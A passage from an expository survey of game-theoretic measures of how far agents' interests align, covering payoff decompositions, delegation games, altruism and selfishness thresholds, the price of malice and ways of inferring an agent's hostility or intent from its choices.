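(u_A(a, b) − min u_A(a, b′)) / (max u_A(a, b′) − min u_A(a, b′)).

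Here b is B's actual choice, and the minimum and maximum range over everything B could have done. The result is 0 if B gave A the worst possible payoff and 1 if B gave it the best. With random strategies, the formula uses expected payoffs.

When A cooperates in the link-sharing game, it gets 3 if B cooperates and 0 if B defects, so B scores 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. When A defects, it gets 5 if B cooperates and 1 if B defects, so B's scores are the same. If B cooperates with 30% probability, it scores 0.3. At the game's only equilibrium, both programs defect, so each scores 0 towards the other.

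B's own payoff does not appear in the formula, so the players' units don't need to be compared. Changing the units of A's payoff doesn't affect the score either, because the change cancels out. For the same reason, B scores 0 whether its choice makes A lose a millisecond or a month's work, provided nothing B could have done was worse for A. The score also doesn't depend on what B gave up. In the file-backup example, with the other users treated as one party, running no backup and running it at night both score 1, although the owner loses 4 by running none. The evening backup scores 0.75, the single midday backup 0.25 and the two midday backups 0.

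The score is undefined when B's choice makes no difference to A, because the numerator and denominator are then both 0. Turner suggested counting such cases as 1, since B cannot act against A's interests. Kosoy preferred to leave them undefined, because one could just as well say that B is doing its worst. Such cases arise even in ordinary games such as matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they don't. If A shows heads half the time, as it does in equilibrium, B can't affect A's expected payoff. Kosoy suggested avoiding this problem by letting B choose after seeing A's strategy.

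Turner accepted Kosoy's answer, but another participant objected that it answers a different question, because an outcome may be good or bad for A, whereas alignment seems to be a property of agents and their incentives. Kosoy's formula describes a single choice in a single situation, so using it to measure incentives requires an assumption about how B chooses. If B always makes its best reply, and its choice makes a difference, it scores 0 in a two-player zero-sum game and 1 in a common-payoff game, the extremes Turner wanted. Without the best-reply assumption, the parent who lets a child win at Connect Four scores 1 in a zero-sum game.

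### How far a game's payoffs agree

Economists had already tried to measure agreement from the payoff table alone. Zizzo and Tan, in *Game Harmony as a Predictor of Cooperation in 2 x 2 Games*, treat constant-sum games as perfectly disharmonious and coordination games as perfectly harmonious, with most games in between. The simplest measure of harmony is the correlation between the two players' payoffs across all outcomes. It is 1 in a common-payoff game, −1 in a two-player zero-sum game, and about −0.69 in the link-sharing game. Unlike the total payoff, the correlation doesn't change if we rescale one player's payoffs.

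Such measures can partly predict behaviour. In *Perceived harmony, similarity and cooperation in 2 x 2 games*, Zizzo and Tan analysed experiments in Oxford and Frankfurt an der Oder. They separated the data by experiment, country and what players had already learned. Simple statistical models could then explain around half of the variation in average cooperation rates, but only where one of their measures, an index of similarity, was valid.

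Correlation weights every outcome equally, including outcomes that no sensible player would choose. Suppose A alone chooses whether A and B get 1 each or 2 each. Their interests agree perfectly. If A also gets the option of losing 100 so that B gains 100, the correlation drops almost to −1, although A will still choose 2 each.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, do not reduce the game to one number. They split every two-player game into a common-payoff game and a zero-sum game that add up to the original. In each outcome, the common part gives both players the average of their payoffs, and the zero-sum part gives each the difference between its own payoff and that average:

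(u_A, u_B) = ((u_A + u_B)/2, (u_A + u_B)/2) + ((u_A − u_B)/2, (u_B − u_A)/2).

If A defects and B cooperates, A gets 5 and B gets 0. The average is 2.5, so the cell splits into (2.5, 2.5) and (2.5, −2.5). The whole link-sharing game splits as follows.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Common-payoff part | Zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
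| A cooperates, B defects | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other program does, a program does better in the common part by cooperating and in the zero-sum part by defecting. When A defects against a cooperator, it gains 2.5 in the zero-sum part and loses 0.5 in the common part, for a net gain of 2. When A defects against a defector, it gains the same 2.5 in the zero-sum part but loses 1.5 in the common part, for a net gain of 1.

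Applying the split to the change made by a single act, rather than to a whole game, separates the two senses of "adversary". The change in the common part is half the change in welfare, so it corresponds to the 2005 definition. The change in the zero-sum part shows how far the actor got ahead of the other player. When the vandal gives up 1 to make the victim lose 10, the common part falls by 5.5 and the vandal's zero-sum part rises by 4.5, which a player who cared only about being ahead would count as a success.

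Kalai and Kalai use the split to work out what two players should agree on if they can pay each other. In their main example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. Each does better at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and make $300 and $100. If the second went to the airport instead, they would make $600 and $80.

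The $600 and $80 split into a common part of $340 each and a zero-sum part of $260 and −$260. No outcome has a higher common part, so the vendors should choose this one. To divide the money, Kalai and Kalai consider what would happen if the vendors played only the zero-sum part. The first vendor could then guarantee itself $100 more than the vendors' average by going to the beach. It should therefore get $440 and the second $240, so the first pays the second $160. In their longer paper, *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (2011), they describe the zero-sum part as a hypothetical contest in which each player shows how far it could outplay the other, without ever having to carry out its threats.

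The longer paper also gives an example in which one player can sacrifice $1 so that the other gains $3, or decline, which leaves both with $0. Kalai and Kalai recommend the sacrifice in exchange for a payment of $2, which makes an altruistic act mutually beneficial by leaving each player with $1.

All of this requires a common currency, because both parts of the split depend on the units of each player's payoffs.

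Other decompositions avoid comparing payoffs between players by looking only at what each player gains from its own choices, but they can class the prisoner's dilemma as a game of aligned interests. According to *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025), every game splits into a potential game, where interests are aligned, and a harmonic game, where they are opposed. In a potential game, each outcome can be given a single number such that, whenever one player switches alone, the number changes by what that player gains. The prisoner's dilemma is a potential game, with 0 for mutual cooperation, 2 for each outcome with a lone defector and 3 for mutual defection. Switching to defection raises the number by 2 against a cooperator and by 1 against a defector, which is exactly what the defector gains. On this account, the programs' interests in the link-sharing game are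 completely aligned, even though they lead to the outcome that is worst for both together.

*Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) splits games more finely, into four parts, one of which is equivalent to both a zero-sum game and a common-interest game. For example, suppose each of two programs gets 1 by sending and 0 by not sending, whatever the other does. If each also got 1 when the other sent, they would have a common payoff. If each instead lost 1 when the other sent, the game would be zero-sum. Neither change affects what a program gains by sending, so we can't tell from incentives alone whether the programs help or harm each other. Another part holds the payoffs that a player receives but cannot influence, which can include much of the harm. If sending gained the sender 1 and reduced the other program's payoff by 3, that entire loss would belong to this part.

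Anyone using a measure of harmony or alignment therefore needs to specify whether it tracks incentives or effects on others. Effects matter more for labelling behaviour adversarial or altruistic, so Kalai and Kalai's split is more useful than the incentive-based splits wherever the agents share a currency.

### Delegation games

The measures so far treat each player as a single party, but a program in an open system acts for an owner, and the two may want different things. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models several people, called principals, who each delegate their decisions to their own machine, called an agent. The agents and principals have separate payoff tables. Outcomes can be poor because an agent fails to serve its principal, which is a problem of control, or because the agents work badly together, which is a problem of cooperation.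 Each problem can come from conflicting preferences or a lack of ability, so there are four measures.

Individual alignment compares the preferences of an agent and its principal. Sourbut and colleagues first shift and rescale both utility functions to a standard form, so that two functions with the same preferences become identical. The alignment is 1 minus half the distance between them. It is 1 if the agent wants exactly what its principal wants and 0 if it wants the opposite. In their experiments, each function has an average of 0 and a length of 1, and the measure then depends only on the correlation ρ between the two:

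alignment = 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2).

Collective alignment compares the agents' preferences with one another. It averages the distance between each agent's preferences and those of an imaginary agent that cares only about total welfare, giving more weight to agents with more at stake. Collective alignment is 1 when all the agents have the same preferences.

For example, two self-driving cars can each take a motorway worth 6 or a beachfront road worth 2. Congestion costs each car 3 if both choose the motorway and 2 if both choose the beachfront. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and the total is 6. Cooperation could raise the total to 8 by sending one car to the beachfront. The total would be 12 if each car could have the motorway to itself, but the last 4 is out of reach because both cars do best alone on the same road. With the settings from the experiments,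 the cars' collective alignment is about 0.35, compared with 0.08 for the link-sharing programs.

Collective alignment depends on the relative scale of the players' payoffs as well as on how opposed their interests are. It is 0 in an ordinary two-player zero-sum game. If we multiply one player's payoffs by ten, as in the earlier version of rock–paper–scissors, it rises to about 0.67, even though the players still want opposite outcomes. The total payoff then depends mostly on that player's payoffs, so the conflict reduces it relatively little.

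The remaining two measures describe how the agents play. Individual capability shows where an agent's own payoff falls between the worst and best it could have got, given what the others did. This is Kosoy's formula with the agent's own payoff in place of the other player's. If A backs off in the link-sharing game, its individual capability is 0 when we count only its own data, so an altruist looks incompetent. If A's effective utility includes B's payoff, A may be perfectly capable but poorly aligned with an owner who cares only about A's data.

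Collective capability measures how much welfare the agents achieve together. For agents that are individually fully capable, the scale runs from the welfare at the worst Nash equilibrium to the highest possible welfare. In the link-sharing game these totals are 2 and 6, so a total of 5 would score 0.75. Sourbut and colleagues do not specify how agents improve on the equilibrium. They might do so through promises, norms or communication.

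They show that good control is not enough to guarantee high welfare. A game can have a single equilibrium that wastes almost all the available welfare even if every agent is perfectly capable and perfectly aligned with its principal. Near-perfect collective alignment doesn't rule this out either. An operator therefore cannot conclude from a group's poor results that any agent was disloyal, incompetent or hostile.

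Even perfect scores for individual alignment and both kinds of capability guarantee only a Pareto optimal outcome for the principals. Suppose one outcome gives two principals 4 and 5, and another gives them 5 and 3. The first has the higher total. But if the first principal's agent has the same preferences on a scale ten times larger, the agents' totals are 45 and 53, and they choose the second. The agents cooperate perfectly, but they give the first principal's preferences ten times the weight, which the principals never agreed to.

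Sourbut and colleagues tested the measures on randomly generated games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with all four measures, and alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordination is easy in such small games.

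## How altruistic and malicious agents change total welfare

An agent's altruism weight describes what it wants for the others, but the agent's effect on the group also depends on how the others respond. Suppose both programs in the link-sharing game put the same weight α on each other's payoff. If B cooperates, A's effective utility is 3 + 3α for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so A cooperates once α reaches 2/3. If B defects, A's effective utility is 5α for cooperating and 1 + α for defecting, so A cooperates once α reaches 1/4.

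| Altruism weight of both programs | What happens | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Both defect | 2 |
| 1/4 to 2/3 | One cooperates and the other defects | 5 |
| Above 2/3 | Both cooperate | 6 |

In the middle range, each program does better to back off if the other sends, and to send if the other backs off. As in Chicken, they may fail to coordinate on which of them gives way. In another equilibrium, both choose at random. With a weight of 0.3, each then backs off only about 15% of the time, and total welfare averages 2.9.

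In this game, altruism can add 4 to the total, but hostility cannot lower it because selfish programs already reach the worst outcome. A program with a negative weight defects, just as a selfish one does, so the total is 2 either way.

### How much altruism a game needs

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add k times the social welfare to every player's payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest k at which an outcome with the highest social welfare is also a Nash equilibrium. To find it, they take each profitable deviation from the best outcome and divide the player's gain by the group's loss. The largest of these ratios is the selfishness level. If several outcomes tie for best, they use the one that needs the smallest k. In the link-sharing game, a program that abandons mutual cooperation gains 2 and lowers the total by 1, so the level is 2.

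Social welfare includes the player's own payoff, so a fraction k corresponds to an altruism weight of k/(1 + k), which is 2/3 here. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) call the threshold in this form the "altruism level" in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*.

Apt and Schäfer's ratio of a player's gain to the group's loss is the inverse of Pěchouček's test for adversarial action. The more adversarial a temptation looks by that test, the less altruism is needed to remove it. If the group loses ten times what a player gains by leaving the best outcome, an altruism weight of 1/11 is enough to prevent the move.

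The selfishness level also depends on the size of the group. In a public goods game, players pay into a fund, which an authority multiplies by some factor and shares equally among them. If the factor is 2, the selfishness level is 0.5 with 4 players and 0.98 with 100. If the factor is 3, it is 0.125 with 4 players. Apt and Schäfer point out that people in experiments also contribute less in larger groups and more when the factor is higher.

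A high selfishness level doesn't mean that selfishness does a lot of damage. If mutual defection in the link-sharing game gave each program 2 instead of 1, selfish programs would fall short of the best total by 2 instead of 4, but the level would still be 2. The level also stays the same if we rescale everyone's payoffs together, but it changes if we rescale only one player's. If we multiply B's payoffs by ten, the best total comes from B exploiting A. A's only profitable switch then gives A 1 more and lowers the group's total by 39, so the level drops from 2 to 1/39.

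In some games, including the tragedy of the commons, where people overuse a shared resource, the level is infinite. Apt and Schäfer's conclusion that concern for the group's welfare cannot bring about cooperation in these games holds only for the exact optimum. Suppose two companies each choose how much traffic to send, and each unit is worth 1 minus the total traffic. The best total payoff is 0.25, and selfish companies get a total of 0.222. At the optimum, a tiny increase in one company's traffic benefits that company but hardly changes the total, so the ratio of the company's gain to the group's loss has no upper limit. Yet with an altruism weight of 0.5, the companies get 0.245, or 98% of the best total.

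### Agents that learn to share

These calculations need a payoff table, which most realistic settings don't have. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimated the threshold by training agents in Markov games (also called stochastic games). Each agent kept a share s of its reward and divided the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest s at which all the agents still prefer to cooperate. In the link-sharing game it is 0.6, because a program that keeps 60% of its own payoff and gets 40% of the other's gives the other's payoff a weight of 2/3 relative to its own.

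Willis and colleagues used three simulated worlds from the Melting Pot test suite. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples, which grow back more slowly as a patch empties and never return once it is bare. In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. In Externality Mushrooms, five agents choose among mushrooms that reward the eater, everybody, or everybody except the eater.

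The agents started alone and learned by trial and error as Willis and colleagues added others. Without sharing, groups of two to four did well in Commons Harvest, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches bare. Willis and colleagues then raised the shared portion step by step, with five runs for each world, and took the largest s whose total reward was not statistically worse than the best.

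| World | Self-interest level | Equivalent altruism weight |
|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.40 |
| Clean Up | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| Externality Mushrooms | Not a dilemma | None needed |

In Commons Harvest, the agents collected 295 apples on average when they kept 33% of their rewards and 540 when they kept 29%. The Clean Up estimate is less certain. Agents collected 4,173 apples when they kept 29% and 4,613 when they kept 25%, a difference with a p-value of 0.06. Willis and colleagues used a significance cut-off of 0.1. With the more common 0.05, Clean Up would have had the same range as Commons Harvest.

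After the agents began sharing in Clean Up, one became a full-time cleaner and picked no apples. The cleaner was altruistic if judged only by the apples it picked, but it was earning a share of everyone else's harvest.

Performance fell slightly with sharing in Externality Mushrooms. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating the kind that rewards everybody. The agents had already learned to do this in the first stage of training.

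Xu and colleagues also used Clean Up with seven agents and compared two versions of full altruism. One group maximised the sum of everyone's rewards. The other maximised the sum of the logarithms of those rewards, which ranks outcomes by the Nash product and so favours equal shares. The group using logarithms picked about 120 apples per episode, while the group using the plain sum picked about 40. In the plain-sum group, two agents did all the picking while the others cleaned or did nothing.

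A group that succeeded in maximising the sum could not have collected fewer apples than the other group, so the shortfall must come from how the agents learned. Xu and colleagues suggest that when an agent receives credit for everyone's apples, it can't easily tell from its reward how its own actions contributed. When they varied the weight in the logarithmic version, agents trained with their main method also collected the fewest apples under full altruism, and the most at a weight of 0.7. Willis and colleagues likewise got their best results at the self-interest level rather than with a fully shared reward. An altruism weight that is optimal in theory may therefore be too high for agents that still have to learn what to do.

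Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also requires less altruism in the logarithmic version. If we add 1 to every link-sharing payoff, so that each has a logarithm, the threshold falls from 2/3 to about 0.29, though this second figure depends on where we set zero. The threshold falls because exploiting a cooperator raises the defector's payoff by half, from 4 to 6, but cuts the cooperator's by three quarters, from 4 to 1.

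### When altruism lowers welfare

The economist Kenneth Corts argued in 2006 that altruism can lower total welfare by creating a coordination problem that selfish agents would not have. He also argued that partial altruism can lower welfare even without a coordination problem.

In one coordination problem, two programs exchange messages, and each can use an old or a new protocol. Both get 4 if they both use the new one and 2 if they both use the old one. If only one upgrades, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A selfish program upgrades whatever the other does, so two selfish programs get a total of 8. But when both use the old protocol, upgrading alone raises a program's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 2. Two programs with a weight above 1/2 may therefore both keep the old protocol to avoid harming each other, for a total of 4.

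As an example of partial altruism, suppose A can lend B some memory, lowering its own payoff by 1. B can run a quiet job or a noisy one. The noisy job slows A down and is worth running only with the extra memory. Each pair of payoffs lists A's first.

| | B runs the quiet job | B runs the noisy job |
|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't lend** | 10, 3 (total 13) | 3, 1 (total 4) |
| **A lends** | 9, 6 (total 15) | 2, 10 (total 12) |

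If both are selfish, A doesn't lend, B runs the quiet job, and the total is 13. If both have a weight of 0.5, A lends whatever B does. B then gains 4 by running the noisy job, and A's loss of 7 counts for only 3.5 to B, so B runs it and the total falls to 12. If both have a weight of 1, A lends, B runs the quiet job, and the total is 15. A little concern for each other lowers the total here because it is enough to make A lend but not enough to stop B from running the noisy job.

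In *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024) study a very large population in which agents meet in pairs and all have the same two actions. Selfish agents maximise their own payoffs, and altruists choose whichever action would raise average welfare from its current level. Hill and colleagues prove that altruists can make an equilibrium worse only if welfare is a convex function of the share of agents who take a given action. This means that the graph of welfare curves upwards, so populations split between the two actions do relatively badly.

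If a large population plays the protocol game and a share u keeps the old protocol, the average payoff is 4 − 5u + 3u², which is convex and lowest at u = 5/6. Above that share, each upgrade lowers the average, so altruists who make up more than 5/6 of the population can all keep the old protocol. In the link-sharing game, if a share u cooperates, the average payoff is 1 + 3u − u², which is concave. Altruists can only raise the average in this game. If a tenth of the population is altruistic, it rises from 1 to 1.29.

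Hill and colleagues' own example is a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 21 each, two defectors get 20 each, and a lone defector gets 22 while the cooperator gets 1. If at least 47% of the population is altruistic, one equilibrium has 47% cooperating and an average payoff of about 16, a fifth less than a selfish population gets. The population is unlikely to stay there for long, because if slightly more agents cooperate, every altruist prefers to cooperate. The poor equilibrium in the protocol game is more worrying, because small changes don't move the population away from it.

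Altruists can also weaken other agents' reasons to contribute. *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012) studies artificial currencies, such as credits that users of a file-sharing network earn by supplying files and spend on requests. Ordinary users supply files until they have saved enough credits. If too many credits are in circulation, everyone feels rich and nobody wants to work, as happened at the Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op, where parents paid one another in coupons.

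Altruists, who supply files whether or not anyone pays them, have the same effect as extra money. Kash and colleagues prove that free service makes ordinary users better off up to the point where the currency crashes and ordinary users stop supplying files. Suppose receiving a file adds 1 to a user's utility, supplying one subtracts 0.1, and a tenth of users have no credits at any given time. Without altruists, ordinary users gain an average of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, per request, because nine-tenths of requests can be paid for and each of those produces a net gain of 0.9. If altruists meet half the requests and the currency still works, the average rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.81, or about 0.91. If the currency has crashed, the average is only 0.5, because only the altruists supply files.

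Kash and colleagues also calculate how many altruists would make it pointless for anyone else to work. If each user can meet 1% of requests and makes one request a day, the answer is just over 1,145. The chance that none of them can meet a given request is then about 1 in 100,000. A patient user who values the future as much as 10,000 days' worth of requests would gain at most 0.1 from having credits, which is no more than the cost of supplying one file. At that point, though, the crash does ordinary users little harm, because altruists meet almost every request. The damage comes when there are enough altruists to discourage the others but too few to replace them. A designer can avoid it by reducing the money supply as the number of altruists grows. (These welfare figures leave out the altruists themselves, who may enjoy the work or may be wearing themselves out.)

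### When malice helps

The price of malice is the ratio between the cost to society with some malicious players and the cost when everyone is selfish. *When Selfish Meets Evil* introduced it with a game about computer viruses. Each computer in a network can pay 1 for protection or risk infection, which costs L. A virus starts at a random computer and spreads to every unprotected computer it can reach through other unprotected computers. With n computers, one in a connected unprotected group of size k expects to lose L · k/n. Malicious computers pretend to have protection. The cost to society leaves out malicious players' own costs, because otherwise they could raise it by harming themselves.

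Suppose 99 computers stand in a line and infection causes a loss of 11, so a computer in an unprotected group of k has an expected loss of k/9. Selfish computers may settle into unprotected groups of nine, with one protected computer between each group and the next. Each computer's expected loss is then 1, for a total of 99. If one of the nine protected computers is lying about its protection, two groups merge into one of 19, and its 18 honest members each have an expected loss of 19/9. The total rises to 118, a price of malice of about 1.2.

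Now suppose the computers know that one of them is lying, but not which one, and each prepares for the worst case. Groups of nine are no longer stable, because every member fears being in a group of 19. The computers might settle into groups of four, which become groups of nine at worst. Eighteen computers really have protection, 72 expect to lose 4/9 each, and the eight next to the liar expect to lose 1 each. The total loss is 58, much less than when everyone was honest and selfish, because fear leads the computers to get protection that also benefits their neighbours. But this depends on extreme caution. A computer that worked out how unlikely it was to be next to the liar would have less reason to protect itself.

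Malicious players can help the other players even when those players do not fear them. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *Congestion games with malicious players*, studied traffic in which rational players minimise their own delay and malicious players maximise the rational players' average delay. They found that when a malicious player takes control of some of the traffic, the remaining rational players may have shorter delays, an effect they call the "windfall of malice".

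A small road network shows how this can happen. Each of 100 drivers can go north or south, and both routes have one narrow road and one wide road, in opposite orders. A narrow road takes one minute for each car on it, and a wide road always takes 100 minutes. A shortcut lets drivers use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. It takes no time for up to 60 cars, but beyond that a queue builds up until the shortcut is no faster than the other routes.

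| | Drivers using the shortcut | Cars on each narrow road | Queue at the shortcut | Each driver's trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut | 0 | 50 | None | 150 minutes |
| Shortcut open | 60 | 80 | 20 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Saboteur adds 10 cars to the shortcut | 50 | 75 | 25 minutes | 175 minutes |

The shortcut makes everyone slower because it draws more drivers onto the narrow roads, an effect known as Braess's paradox. The saboteur's cars crowd out ten of those drivers, which saves everyone five minutes. The saboteur still has no reason to move its cars if it takes the drivers' routes as given. Its cars keep 50 drivers in a 25-minute queue, a total delay of 1,250 minutes. Moving the cars to a narrow road would delay 75 drivers by ten minutes each, a total of only 750.

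*Fear in Mediation* examines whether a mediator who proposes actions to the players can achieve the windfall of malice without a malicious player. The technique improves on the best Nash equilibrium in some games, but it provably cannot do so in the congestion games that Babaioff and colleagues studied.

### One deviant among learning agents

Engineers sometimes want agents to find the best joint outcome without communicating. The turbines in a wind farm, for example, slow the wind for those behind them, and no one has an accurate model of the whole farm. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) studies learning rules that use only an agent's own past actions and payoffs. Under one well-known rule, a content agent repeats its action and rarely experiments. If its payoff changes, it usually becomes discontent and tries random actions until it becomes content again, which is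 more likely after a high payoff. If every agent follows this rule, and every subset of agents can affect someone outside it, the group plays the outcome with the highest total payoff almost all the time.

Shah and Marden ask what happens when one agent doesn't follow the rule. Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 0.5 for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 0.8 and the cooperator gets 0. Two agents that follow the rule learn to cooperate, for a total of 1. If one of them always cooperates instead, the other learns to defect, and the total falls to 0.8. The stubborn agent takes the right action for the group, but because it never reacts, its partner is never penalized for exploiting it.

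A selfish deviant can gain from the same weakness. Suppose the deviant follows the rule but gives the rule false payoffs, replacing 0.8 with 0.9, 0.5 with 0.02 and 0.2 with 0.01. The outcome in which it exploits its partner then appears to have the highest total, 0.9, while mutual cooperation appears to total only 0.52. The pair settles on exploitation, and the deviant gets 0.8 instead of 0.5.

No rule of the same kind would solve either problem. Shah and Marden construct two games in which one player's payoffs are identical once another player is stubborn, even though the group's best outcome requires the first player to act differently in each game. They also prove that no such rule can both lead to the highest total in every game of this type and leave every agent without a reason to deviate. Communication might help, since agents that see only their own payoffs cannot detect a deviant.

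### Judging an agent by its act or by its presence

The 2005 definition holds everyone else's actions fixed, so it can classify an agent as adversarial even when its presence helps the group. With the drivers' routes fixed, the saboteur's cars cause 1,250 minutes of delay and the saboteur gains only its enjoyment of the harm, so keeping them on the shortcut is adversarial. Yet without the saboteur, the drivers would lose another 500 minutes in total. In the memory example, the definition classifies A's loan as cooperative as well as altruistic, because lending raises the total from 4 to 12 while B is running the noisy job. But if A had never been willing to lend, the total would have been 13.

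In both examples the verdict on the act agrees with the agent's preference, but neither the verdict nor the preference predicts how the agent's presence changes welfare. An operator who wants to discourage particular acts can reasonably hold the other agents' actions fixed when judging them, since a saboteur shouldn't escape a penalty because the drivers adapted well. To decide which agents to admit, however, an operator has to compare the likely outcomes with and without them, which requires a model of how everyone else will respond.

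Agents' preferences predict their effects on welfare better when the agents foresee how others will respond. If A chooses first and knows that B will respond to a loan by taking the noisy job, A's effective utility at a weight of 0.5 is 7 for lending and 11.5 for refusing, so A refuses. An altruistic program that could upgrade first would do so, expecting the other to follow. A saboteur with the same foresight would put its ten cars on a narrow road, raising every driver's trip from 180 minutes to 185. Babaioff and colleagues describe the malicious player that produces their windfall as "myopically malicious" because it lacks this foresight. Foresight is less useful against a currency crash, because a single altruist who stopped supplying free files would not give anyone else a reason to start working again.

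## Inferring hostility or altruism from behaviour

An operator who wants to predict how an agent will affect a group needs to know the agent's goal, and usually has to infer it from the agent's behaviour. A single action is rarely enough to infer it. In the link-sharing game, program A may send at full rate to increase its own payoff, to leave B with nothing, or because a faulty sensor reports an empty link. A may even be fairly altruistic, since sending at full rate when it expects B to back off shows only that its altruism weight α is below 2/3.

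The observer also has to know what A expected B to do. With a weight of 0.5, A sends if it expects B to back off, and backs off if it expects B to send. An observer who saw A sending and wrongly assumed that A had expected B to send too would conclude that A's weight was below 0.25.

Backing off is no easier to interpret. A may care about B, but it may also be keeping a promise, hoping for a favour in return, or responding to a sensor that always reports congestion.

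### Choices that separate attitudes

A better test is to offer A choices that selfish, hostile and altruistic agents would make differently. In the following choices, A alone decides, so its expectations about B don't matter. A's payoff is listed first.

| Options | Selfish A | Hostile A | Altruistic A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) or (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (4, 0) if α is below −0.2 | (5, 5) |
| (4, 6) or (5, 0) | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | (4, 6) if α is above 1/6 |

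A prefers (4, 0) to (5, 5) only if 4 is more than 5 + 5α, which means α is below −0.2. It prefers (4, 6) to (5, 0) only if 4 + 6α is more than 5, which means α is above 1/6. If A picks (5, 5) and (5, 0), α is between −0.2 and 1/6. The operator can narrow this range by changing the stakes. For example, offering A a choice between (4, 0) and (5, 20) would reveal weaker hostility, because A would prefer (4, 0) whenever α is below −0.05.

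A mistake can still look like hostility. Suppose one program in 100 is hostile, a hostile program picks (4, 0) 95% of the time, and any other program picks it by mistake 5% of the time. After one such choice, the probability that the program is hostile is only 16%, because hostile programs are so rare. After two it is 78%, and after three it is 99%. But this calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. If (4, 0) is always listed first, a program with a bug that makes it select the first option would pick (4, 0) every time, so the operator should also vary the order of the options.

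Damer and Gini extended this approach to whole games. In *Cooperation without exploitation between self-interested agents*, an agent plays a series of randomly generated games against the same opponent, each only once. Each player has 16 actions and can see all the payoffs. The opponent's attitude is its altruism weight towards the agent, which normally lies between −1 and 1.

The agent starts with 400 guesses about its opponent. Each guess combines an attitude, a belief about the agent's own attitude, and a rule for choosing among equilibria. After every game, the agent multiplies each guess's weight by the probability that guess had given to the opponent's actual move. When a few guesses have most of the weight, the agent replaces the set with new guesses close to those few. A choice from 16 actions reveals more than a choice from two, because the opponent has rejected 15 alternatives rather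 than one.

Damer and Gini tested the method on opponents whose attitudes changed. It handled gradual change fairly well. Even when the opponent's attitude typically shifted by 0.5 from one game to the next, the agent's predictions were about as good as naming the right action 55% of the time. It handled sudden change less well, and the agent learned nothing useful once the opponent had more than a 5% chance per game of switching to an unrelated attitude. The method also requires the opponent to play an equilibrium of the game as modified by its attitude, and the agent to know what every outcome is worth to both players.

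### Intentional acts and adversarial agents

An agent's weight does not show whether it did a particular harm on purpose. Pěchouček calls an action by A intentionally adversarial if it meets four conditions:

- the action is adversarial
- A knows this
- A expects the other agents to act in a particular way
- A carries out the action

A must therefore know that it could have done something better for the group. Limited computing power or missing information can make an adversarial act unintentional.

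These conditions concern what A knows, not what it aims to do. A program that knows it is overloading a server and continues out of indifference is as intentionally adversarial as one that aims to crash the server. A failed attack is not intentionally adversarial, because it does no harm and so does not meet the first condition. This would be the case if A flooded a server that was already offline. An agent could also avoid the label by never checking how its actions affect others.

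The definition of an adversarial agent is much cruder. An agent is adversarial if it has ever performed an adversarial action, intentionally or not. A well-meaning program that makes one adversarial mistake per 1,000 actions on average has a 63% chance of becoming adversarial within its first 1,000 actions, and nothing it does later can remove the label. A saboteur that has not yet attacked is not adversarial under this definition. Making an attack inevitable does not change this, because Pěchouček explicitly excludes such preparations.

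Pěchouček suggests counting only actions within a time window, or only those directed at a particular community. If only the last 100 actions count, the well-meaning program would have the label about 10% of the time, but a saboteur that attacks once every 200 actions would avoid it half the time. A window also treats a mistake and an attack alike. It would be better to count only intentional acts within the window, or to compare an agent's rate of harmful acts with the rate expected from honest mistakes.

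*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention by the agent's reasons for acting. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. Applying this test requires knowing the agent's utility function and its beliefs about what its actions would cause.

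Suppose the network operator again charges 3 for sending at full rate, and B backs off. If A has an altruism weight of −1, it values each outcome at its own payoff minus B's. Sending is worth 2 (2 − 0) and backing off is worth 0 (3 − 3), so A sends. If B were going to get 3 either way, sending would be worth −1 (2 − 3) and backing off would still be worth 0, so A would back off. A therefore sends in order to deprive B, and B's loss is intentional.

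This rough form of the test can miss mixed motives. Without the charge, the same program would send even if that didn't affect B, because the extra data is reason enough. B's loss then doesn't count as intended, although A wants it.

The operator could also apply the test experimentally by moving B's traffic to a spare link, letting A find out, and seeing whether A keeps paying the charge. If A stops, it was probably paying to obstruct B.

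Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blame separately and as a matter of degree. The blame for a bad outcome, compared with a given alternative, is

δ · (N − c)/N,

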